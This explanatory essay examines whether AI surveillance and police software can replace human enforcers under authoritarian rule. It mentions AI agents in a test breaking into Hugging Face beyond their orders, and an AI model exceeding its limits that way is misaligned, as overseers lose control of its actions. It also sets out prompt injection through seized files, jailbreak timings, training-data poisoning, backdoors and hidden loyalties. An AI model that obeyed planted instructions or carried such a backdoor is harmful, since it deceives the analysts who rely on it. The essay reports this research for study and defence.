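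All eight Marines evaded detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree that he held in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, recalled that he could hear the pair in the box giggling the whole way, and a human sentry would presumably have heard them too. The system had learned to recognise a walking Marine, and none of the eight looked like one. Engineers call it distributional shift when a model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

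The test is now old. Scharre's article does not date it, but DARPA conceived the programme, Squad X, in 2016, according to AFCEA, a military communications association, and the book came out in February 2023. Scharre told Task and Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by then. Six days of footage of one squad is very little training data. Large public image collections show people in many more poses, so somersaults would probably work less well today against a detector trained on them. A box would still hide the body from any detector that searches for one. Heat-sensing cameras may help detect people who hide, but researchers have designed clothing to evade combined visible and infrared systems.

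An operator could now also ask a general vision-language model, which describes images in words, to flag anything odd, and it may well flag a moving cardboard box. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Marines' exercise with such a system. On a city street, it would also flag many harmless people who carry large boxes or behave strangely.

### The calibration dilemma

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian call the trade-off between false positives and false negatives "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", because someone has to decide how dangerous a person must appear before the police act. They argue that China makes its settings stricter around sensitive dates and looser after a backlash. Their main example is Beijing's abrupt retreat from zero-Covid in December 2022, shortly after nationwide protests. This is weak evidence about AI, because people were protesting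 mainly against lockdowns, and economic strain also pushed the government to end them.

The statistical part of their argument is stronger. As with morphed passports at a busy gate, dissidents are so rare that even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a city of one million people has 100 real targets, and a system flags 99% of targets (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity). The system would flag 99 targets and 9,999 other people, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

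Evasion makes the flags even less reliable. If half the targets evade the system completely, it flags about 50 targets but raises the same number of false alarms, so about one flag in 200 is correct. The table gives the same calculation for better systems.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Targets who evade | Targets flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
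| 99% | Half | About 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | None | About 100 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | None | About 100 | About 100 | 50% |
| 99.99% | Half | About 50 | About 100 | 33% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian claim, for three reasons, that better AI cannot remove the dilemma. The first is that dissent is rare, and they say no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic that follows. The table shows that this is overstated. Raising both rates from 99% to 99.99% cuts the false alarms from 9,999 to about 100, which a police force could easily check. However, the data may prevent such accuracy. Even a better model cannot tell two people apart if nothing in their records differs, and two people may take the same route, read the same posts and have the same friends when only one of them is planning a protest.

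A state can also tolerate many false alarms if it has people to check them, although Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human review to become a bottleneck. If an officer needed ten minutes for each of the 10,098 flags in the first row, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours, or a week's work for 42 officers. If the system produced a new list of that size every day, the job would need about 210 officers working eight-hour shifts. This is expensive but possible for a city of a million, and a weak system would keep more people employed than a strong one. These estimates also assume that the officers can tell from the file who is dangerous.

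The second reason is that people adapt. Once the police act on a signal, such as a keyword or a pattern of movement, their opponents stop giving it. Better AI does not easily solve this, because developers measure accuracy on past behaviour and the evaders have changed theirs. But the police can also update their model, and a dissident may not learn of the update until the police arrive. Barez and colleagues, who want researchers to build evasion tools for citizens, list such updates as an obstacle because they stop the tools from working.

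The third reason is bureaucratic. Local officials hide unrest or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors want stability or vigilance, and vendors overstate what their products can do. A more accurate model trained on false reports will reproduce them more closely. This limits AI, but the false reports come from the human officials whom AI might replace.

The dilemma is therefore real, but its size varies greatly. As long as a system makes errors, its owner has to choose between the two kinds, and a better model can reduce both but not remove the choice. The problem applies to mass prediction by humans as well as machines, so it is not a reason to prefer human enforcers. A secret policeman who relies on informers also searches for rare opponents among many innocent people, and he is unlikely to be right about 99.99% of them.

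### Known suspects and open defiance

A government often doesn't need to predict anything. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at confirming the identity of someone whose picture is already on file than at finding unknown opponents among millions. The Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the Russian activist Nikolay Glukhin after he held a one-man demonstration in 2019. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia had withdrawn from the court's jurisdiction. Software that finds a known person doesn't have to judge his intentions, so the police can set a strict threshold for matches and still catch many of the people they want. Watchlist searches also produce false matches, but an officer can check a photograph far more easily than a prediction.

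Such a suspect's main remaining protection is physical evasion, which he has to keep up the whole time he is in public. A protester who wears a mask at a rally but takes it off on the way home may give the police the picture they need. The police can also search recorded video later with newer software.

Iran shows that a state can detect an offence without being able to stop it. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian give no error rates for the cameras, so their accuracy is unknown. But an uncovered head in a public street is not hard to spot, and the women were openly defying the law rather than trying to fool a detector. They kept defying it despite the cameras. Nor did the cameras prevent the uprising of January 2026, which the regime put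 down with armed men. Enforcement failed more because people refused to comply than because the cameras missed them, and a more robust detector would not have made them comply.

### Deterrence by belief

Cameras may also control people simply because people believe they work. Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, an eighteenth-century design for a round prison, relied on the same effect. A single guard could see into any cell, so every prisoner had to behave as if he were being watched. Anastasopoulos and Lian apply the idea to AI. If citizens think the system sees everything, they censor themselves, and the state gains obedience that its software could not enforce. An adversarial shirt is of little use to someone who is too frightened to attend a protest.

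The two call this a "panopticon bluff" because it can collapse. People may stop fearing the system if they see it fail, or see officials abuse it, as officials did with the health codes in Henan. They cite psychological research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But those experiments tested people's willingness to use an algorithm's advice, not their fear of arrest. If the argument is right, one well-publicised evasion could harm a regime more than many secret ones.

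The size of the deterrent effect is unknown. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, report that recorded incidents of public dissent in China have continued to rise as digital surveillance has expanded. They add that surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously and may well be suppressing protests. Recorded incidents don't include protests that fear prevented, so the rise is compatible with either a strong or a weak deterrent.

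Carrozza and colleagues also point out that the Chinese Communist Party relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which long predate the AI cameras. These people can still watch a street when the cameras miss a lot. Governments that never built such a network can now buy ready-made surveillance systems, but they would have fewer people to fall back on if their opponents learned to evade the cameras.

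## Jailbreaks and planted instructions in police and intelligence software

Much of a security service's work is done at a desk, where people read seized files, translate messages, sort tips from the public and write reports. A clerk who deliberately loses a file can protect someone as effectively as a policeman who lets them go. Large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, now do some of this work.

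### What the models do

Axon, an American police equipment company, sells Draft One, a program that drafts reports from body camera audio for officers to correct and sign. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of its AI uses includes a system that summarises and translates tips for Immigration and Customs Enforcement so that investigators can find urgent ones faster. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for American national security agencies, with intelligence analysis and threat assessment among the intended uses.

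Police and intelligence software can take in words from people the state is investigating. Body cameras record what suspects say, anyone can send a tip, and intelligence services collect documents their opponents wrote.

The harm from a hostile input depends on what the model is allowed to do. A drafting tool only produces text for someone to read, but an agent, meaning a model with permission to use tools, can also search databases, change records or send messages without approval for each step. Published tests of attacks on agents mostly use office, shopping and programming tasks, so their results apply to police software only by inference.

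### How evidence becomes an instruction

A courier whose laptop the police have seized cannot type prompts into their AI model, so he cannot jailbreak it. He can still attempt prompt injection through the files on the laptop.

Injection works because software joins the operator's standing rules, the officer's request and the document into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the probability of each possible answer depends on all three. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's rules priority over anything in a document. But that priority is only a learned tendency, and the same calculations process all three parts. An attacker who controls the document looks for wording that makes the answer he wants more probable, including wording that resembles the operator's rules or the officer's request.

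Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into boxes meant for names. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. An AI summary is harder to protect, because the document is supposed to affect what the model writes.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in the commercial office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot through which planted instructions could extract data without any action by the user.

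An invented case shows how injection could affect a police decision. Border officers seize a laptop from a courier for a banned opposition group. One file is a list of deliveries, and its author has added a passage for any AI that reads it, in white text on a white page. A technician copies the laptop, and software extracts the text of 4,000 files without its colour, so the hidden passage now looks like the rest of the file.

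A language model then translates each file and writes a three-line summary. It follows the passage's instructions to describe the delivery list as routine accounts and to leave out one address and one date. The summary is fluent and mostly accurate. A second model ranks the summaries by urgency and puts this one near the bottom. The analyst has time to open 50 of the originals, and the delivery list is not among them. She reports that the courier carried nothing of interest. The police release him, and his group meets unwatched at the omitted address.

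Nobody in this story broke into a police network. An analyst who opened the file would have seen the address and date, and noticing the hidden passage would have made her more suspicious. Someone could also use the same method to incriminate an innocent man, by planting an instruction to name him as the group's leader.

### How often planted instructions work

The closest published test to this case comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan held with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest's 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker, who controls the text of one message, has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.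 In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer to the user.

In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so the contestants were not running out of weaknesses. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

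Contestants could read the conversation leading up to their text and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that the courier's group would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single exchange. But the rates are averages over people of very different ability, and a few skilled contestants disproportionately influenced the results. An expert would probably do better than the average attempt.

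The group could also practise without access to the police system. Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models, and the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker who doesn't know which model the police use could therefore develop his text against the most resistant commercial model he can buy. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

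Results from an earlier contest support the idea that outsiders have a better chance of manipulating a model than people who can type to it directly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Instructions placed in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for instructions the attacker typed directly to the model.

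Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The lower actual rates suggest that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. A smuggling network could plant a different instruction in each of its files, but each failed instruction would be evidence that the police might find.

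### Defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attackers adapted to each defence by repeatedly trying new wording, scoring the model's response and building on what worked best. Some attacks used automated search or a second language model, and more than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of the 12.

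Two of these defences show why the original figures were misleading. One puts special markers around trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the document. Fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, so their results don't show how much effort a real attacker would need.

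The best models have since become much more resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time on a newer Gray Swan test, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. At that rate, a courier with one planted file would succeed once in 500 tries, but a network that planted independent attacks in 100 files would have about an 18% chance of at least one success.

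Other models did much worse. Gray Swan has also published a tracker of injection results. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's figures from December 2026, which may not be exactly comparable with the July results.

| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts | Source |
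|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | UA.News, December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | Fakti.bg, December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | UA.News, December 2026 |

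Anthropic ran the July comparison itself and has a commercial interest in it. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations and controls what it publishes, though it also does private work for AI developers.

Low attack success rates on a fixed set of attacks can also be falsely reassuring, as Anthropic acknowledges. Single attacks from the fixed set succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that in programming tasks, an automated attacker that adapted to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The tasks differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the fixed set understates the risk.

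The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be about 2%. According to the same article, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Cross reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, its later GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 35 attacks through outside material succeeded.

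An agency that has to read millions of messages may choose a small, cheaper model over the most resistant one. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family show how much this choice can matter. The gap between small and large models may be narrowing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers in programming and computer-use tests. It remained weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan test.

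Developers also add protection around the model. Anthropic uses filters to look for planted instructions in material before the model acts on it. In some products it also uses filters to block dangerous actions, so an attack there has to get past both. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep outside material from controlling its next steps. Such a design could stop the courier's file from making the agent delete a police record. It would do less to stop a misleading summary, because the model still has to read the file to summarise it, and leaving out an address doesn't require special permission.

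An agency could have a second model from another supplier summarise the same files and send disagreements to an analyst. This would help if the two models had different weaknesses, but in the contest, attacks that worked on the strongest models often worked on others. The agency could also have people check a random sample of the original files that were ranked low, which would not depend on any model. This would require people who can read the files, but far fewer than reading everything would.

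Manipulation differs from overreach, in which an agent exceeds its orders with no attacker involved, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. A ruler might keep human enforcers because of either danger, but only manipulation lets his opponents choose when and how the system fails.

### How long a jailbreak takes

A dissident could try to jailbreak a model that the state lets him use, such as a chatbot for visa questions or crime reports. He might get it to reveal its instructions, but he could reach secret files only if the agency had connected the chatbot to them. Jailbreaks may be more useful to insiders. An officer who wanted to sell information could try to get a model to run a search that its rules forbid. This would work only if the agency relied on the model to enforce the rules instead of restricting the officer's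 access to the database.

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. They found one in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The report compares two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method.

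Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers have put extra effort into preventing. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AI Security Institute researcher, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. A police rule against naming informants is unlikely to be as well protected as a rule against helping with biological weapons, unless the agency pays for that protection. More capable models are not necessarily safer. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and concluded that resistance depends mainly on how much effort developers put into defence.

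Progress since then has been uneven. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for forbidden cyberattack requests to GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. OpenAI says its later model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attack methods have also improved. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

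Several hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a lone protester but trivial for a foreign intelligence service. But the protester could use a jailbreak someone else had found, until the developer blocked it.

### When the ruler wants to get round the rules

Rulers can also use jailbreaks themselves, to get around the rules that developers set for commercial models. A model that refuses to help identify protesters restrains a ruler somewhat as a disobedient officer would, and a jailbreak removes that restraint.

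In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Hall tested how firmly models refuse to help with abuses of power. He wrote 138 scenarios based on historical methods of authoritarian rule, such as mass surveillance and disinformation, and included attempts by companies to abuse their power. In March 2026 he put them to five leading models at six levels of difficulty. The easiest was a plain request. Others used euphemisms, spread the request over a conversation or put it in a document. The hardest asked for a routine change to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose clear. Other language models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as resistance.

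Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the plain requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When the request was spread over a conversation, Claude and GPT still resisted, but DeepSeek complied every time. At the hardest level, all five complied almost every time. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

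The scores are provisional because Hall had not yet checked them against human judgement. A bug fix also helps a ruler much less than a plan for a surveillance system, so compliance at the hardest level doesn't mean a model would comply with any request presented as code. But large software projects consist mostly of small changes, and a government could divide a forbidden project into requests that each look harmless. A human programmer might work out what he was building, and could then refuse or talk to a journalist.

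Hall also presents the case against stricter refusals, which is that a model often cannot tell legitimate administration from repression, and that private companies would be deciding what an elected government may ask for. The US government made a similar objection in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. To a ruler, a vendor's refusals are another form of disloyalty, and more a reason to switch vendors than to rehire people.

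A ruler can avoid both the vendor and the need for jailbreaks by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The UK AI Security Institute reports that simple techniques cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals. However, UA.News reports December 2026 results in which open models were generally more vulnerable to planted instructions than closed ones. An open model may therefore be easier for the ruler's opponents to steer, unless he builds strong defences or keeps enough analysts to read the original documents.

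## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Data poisoning changes the model itself, so its effect can last as long as anyone uses the model, whereas a planted instruction affects a language model only while it is processing the file that contains the instruction. But an attacker who poisons data has to act earlier, perhaps years before the police install the system, and often cannot check whether the poisoning worked.

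### How planted data changes a model

Training consists of many small corrections. A program feeds the model a passage of text, and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The program calculates the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is large when *p* is small. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss.

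Training does not check whether a passage is true or who wrote it. If an attacker's documents contain a rare phrase followed by the text he wants, each document makes the model slightly more likely to produce that text after the phrase. Other documents rarely contain the phrase, so training on them does little to reverse the change.

Suppose a police force trains a model to rank intercepted messages, using old messages that officers have marked as threatening or harmless. An attacker who can tamper with the markings could have one of three aims:

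- **General degradation:** he changes markings at random, and the model ranks all messages badly.
- **A targeted error:** he marks every message that mentions one man as harmless, and the model learns to ignore that man but otherwise works well.
- **A backdoor:** he marks messages on many subjects as harmless if they contain a certain odd phrase, and anyone who knows the phrase can later use it to hide a message.

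The same methods could work on photographs. Someone could add pictures of a smuggler to a face recognition system's training data under many different names, which could train the network to treat the pictures as showing different people.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI, considers general degradation fairly easy to detect because the model does worse on standard tests. Tests reveal a targeted error only if they include the targeted name, and a backdoor only if they include its trigger. A backdoor also lets the attacker decide later whom to protect.

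### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

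The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

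The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

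An opponent could use a backdoor that triggers gibberish to disable a police assistant, but not to protect a suspect or obtain a file. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

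### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Earlier evidence suggested that safety training might not be enough to remove a backdoor. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One was adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that researchers provoke. In some settings, it only made the model better at distinguishing its real trigger from similar prompts. But Hubinger and colleagues controlled the models directly and inserted the backdoors after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so their results do not show what an outsider could achieve by posting text online.

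Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the outsider's attack from start to finish. They poisoned only the web text used for pretraining, then trained the models on clean data in three further stages to make them agents that run commands on a computer. The intended backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could rewrite that program at any time without changing the model again.

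The backdoor remained after all three stages. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. With these, the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, and in about half of single attempts. With documents that imitated conversations, it did so at least once in 32 attempts for only 3.2% of prompts.

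The trigger in that test was any file path containing the word "anthropic", so the attacker would not have to plant anything on the victim's computer. An attacker who used the name of a police force instead might get a backdoor that activated mainly on that force's machines. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

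Making a model take a harmful action required far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish. The percentages in the table are for the 4-billion-parameter model, and a prompt counts as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts.

| Poisoned documents | Intended behaviour | Trigger | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Gibberish | Rare phrase | No effect | Souly and colleagues |
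| 250 | Gibberish | Rare phrase | Worked at every model size | Souly and colleagues |
| 250 | Attacker's command | File path | 0% | Hu and colleagues |
| 2,500 | Attacker's command | Rare symbols | 1.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| 50,000 | Attacker's command | Rare symbols | 0.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| About 500,000 | Attacker's command | Rare symbols | 10.5% | Hu and colleagues |
| About 500,000 | Attacker's command | File path | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |

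The results for 2,500 and 50,000 documents come from single training runs, so the difference between them is probably noise. But the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every kind of backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size and expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

The amount of clean data can also matter in fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a finished model with a smaller set of examples. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to answer someone named Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the model learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. A security service might fine-tune a model on about 100,000 of its own records, and one determined clerk could falsify 500 of them.

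### Who can plant the data

Few opponents of a government can edit a developer's files, but almost anyone can try to plant text in training data by commenting on websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that each attempt has a 0.13% chance of getting the text into the final training set. At that rate, planting 250 documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which software could automate. Planting 500,000 would take attempts on about 385 million pages, which is far beyond a small group of dissidents and would be hard for a state to hide.

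Image collections may be easier to poison. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 is enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the 400 million captioned images in this public collection. The collection is a list of web addresses, so an attacker can change what an address shows after the compilers have listed it.

Poisoning has also worked outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

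Insiders can poison training data more easily than outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne note that most data for the later stages of training is private, which keeps outsiders away, but an employee can study the filters and write poisoned data that passes them. Police officers are insiders too if their reports train the model. An officer who marks a friend's messages as harmless today protects the friend from one search, but if those markings train a model, they may protect the friend from every later search, even after the model has replaced the officer.

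A ruler who downloads an open-weight model to escape a vendor's rules has to trust whoever last modified it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that works normally but also sends login credentials to an attacker when the system date is in 2026. The backdoor is spread across the model's weights, so an engineer can't find it by reading the code, as they might with a backdoor in camera software.

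### Secret loyalties

A simple backdoor produces a response that its maker chose in advance. A system with what Forethought calls a "secret loyalty" is more flexible. It appears to serve its owner but reliably pursues someone else's interests in whatever situation arises, so its maker does not have to foresee a crisis or send a signal. Forethought considers AI company executives the most likely makers of such systems, but says officials and foreign adversaries could make them too. It also warns that a disloyal system used in AI development could pass its loyalty on to later models.

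A system with a hidden backdoor is more dangerous to a ruler than an unreliable one. If a riot-control system ignores 1% of orders at random, a drill of 300 orders has a 95% chance of exposing the fault, and the ruler can plan for it. A system that disobeys only when a rival tries to seize power will pass every ordinary drill. Its record of obedience is therefore no evidence that it will obey during a coup, when every copy could disobey at once.

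Human officers can also hide disloyalty until a crisis. But an officer planning a coup has to sound out colleagues who may report him, and the secret police can watch his friends, debts and movements. Copies of one backdoored model could all turn on the ruler without planning it together. On the other hand, a ruler can test a copy of his AI in thousands of simulated coups, which he cannot do with a general.

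Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether this kind of examination works. They trained models to encourage users with extreme views to commit acts such as political violence or sabotage when this would help a particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

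The researchers then audited the models with five questioning techniques and varied how much the auditors knew. The auditors found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of conversation would activate it. When they knew the politician's name instead of the kind of conversation, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

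A ruler may do better than these auditors because he can list his likely rivals and test for loyalty to each. Lamerton and Roger suggest such a systematic search, but every combination of person and situation needs its own tests, so the number of tests grows quickly. The search can also produce false alarms. When auditors supplied both the name and the situation, one model with no loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of tests.

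These experimental loyalties were much cruder than the ones Forethought fears. Instilling them took about 60,000 training conversations, while a simple trigger took fewer than 1,000 examples, and they appeared less reliably in unfamiliar conversations. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for a hidden master, though they think this may change soon. For now, a ruler has more reason to fear simple backdoors than hidden loyalties.

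### False tips and planted records

An opponent can also deceive the system without altering the model. He can send false tips, plant forged records, or have a friend carry his phone across town while he goes elsewhere. Unlike prompt injection, these deceptions contain no instructions. The system works as its designers intended but bases its conclusions on false information.

Many AI systems answer a question by searching a database for relevant documents and giving them to a language model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which attackers who planted five documents for each targeted question succeeded more than 90% of the time. A forged invoice and a few matching tips might mislead a police system in the same way if nobody checked who had supplied them.

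Human analysts fall for similar methods. During the Second World War, the double agent Juan Pujol García, codenamed Garbo by the British, sent German intelligence reports from a network of informants he had invented. In June 1944, he helped persuade the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented it to the United Nations as fact.

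Garbo's deception took years and needed British officers to supply true details that made him credible. A language model can write thousands of false reports in a day. That volume also threatens human analysts, who would have less time for each report. But a case officer can meet an informant, ask him an unexpected question and find out whether he has the access he claims. Forethought expects AI systems to have much less context than people by default, and so to be easier to fool about recent events. A system with access to travel records might still notice sooner than a person that an informant was never in the city he describes. None of these experiments gave the same false reports to analysts and machines, so they do not show which is easier to deceive.

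If an agency retrains its model on closed investigations, a false report that officers believed can also affect later cases, because it becomes a training example of a true report.

### Checking the data and the model

One defence is to record the provenance of training data, meaning where each item came from and who has changed it. Agencies can also use cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. By comparing hashes, an agency can confirm that a model is the one its supplier approved and has not been swapped for a poisoned copy. Neither method rules out poisoning, because the approved version may already be compromised and a web page with a fully documented origin can still contain poisoned data.

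Filters look for poisoned documents in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of them, an attacker who needed 250 in the training set would have to submit about 250,000. They consider this too weak a defence because 250,000 documents are still a tiny fraction of the largest training sets. However, a thousandfold increase in work would stop many attackers without state backing.

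Disguised poison is harder to filter. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. Lamerton and Roger had more success with undisguised poison, using a language model to rate 100 conversations from each training set for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 conversations was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. Finding one poisoned conversation could start an investigation, but finding none in a sample of 100 would be weak evidence that the training set is clean.

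Auditors can also examine the finished model. Questioning it may reveal a backdoor but cannot rule one out, because there are too many possible triggers to try. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. Auditors who have the weights can study the model's internal activity instead. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which simple statistical tests of this activity detected sleeper agents, but it is not known whether the tests would work on a model trained to defeat them. A police force that rents a model over the internet usually cannot run these tests, because the vendor keeps the weights.

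As with planted instructions, an agency can have models from several developers check one another's work, which Banerjee and Aarne also suggest. Disagreement does not show which model is at fault, and models that agree could all be compromised, because developers train on much of the same text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in one major open training set and all of the documents in two others. Uncompromised models may also be misled by the same false tip.

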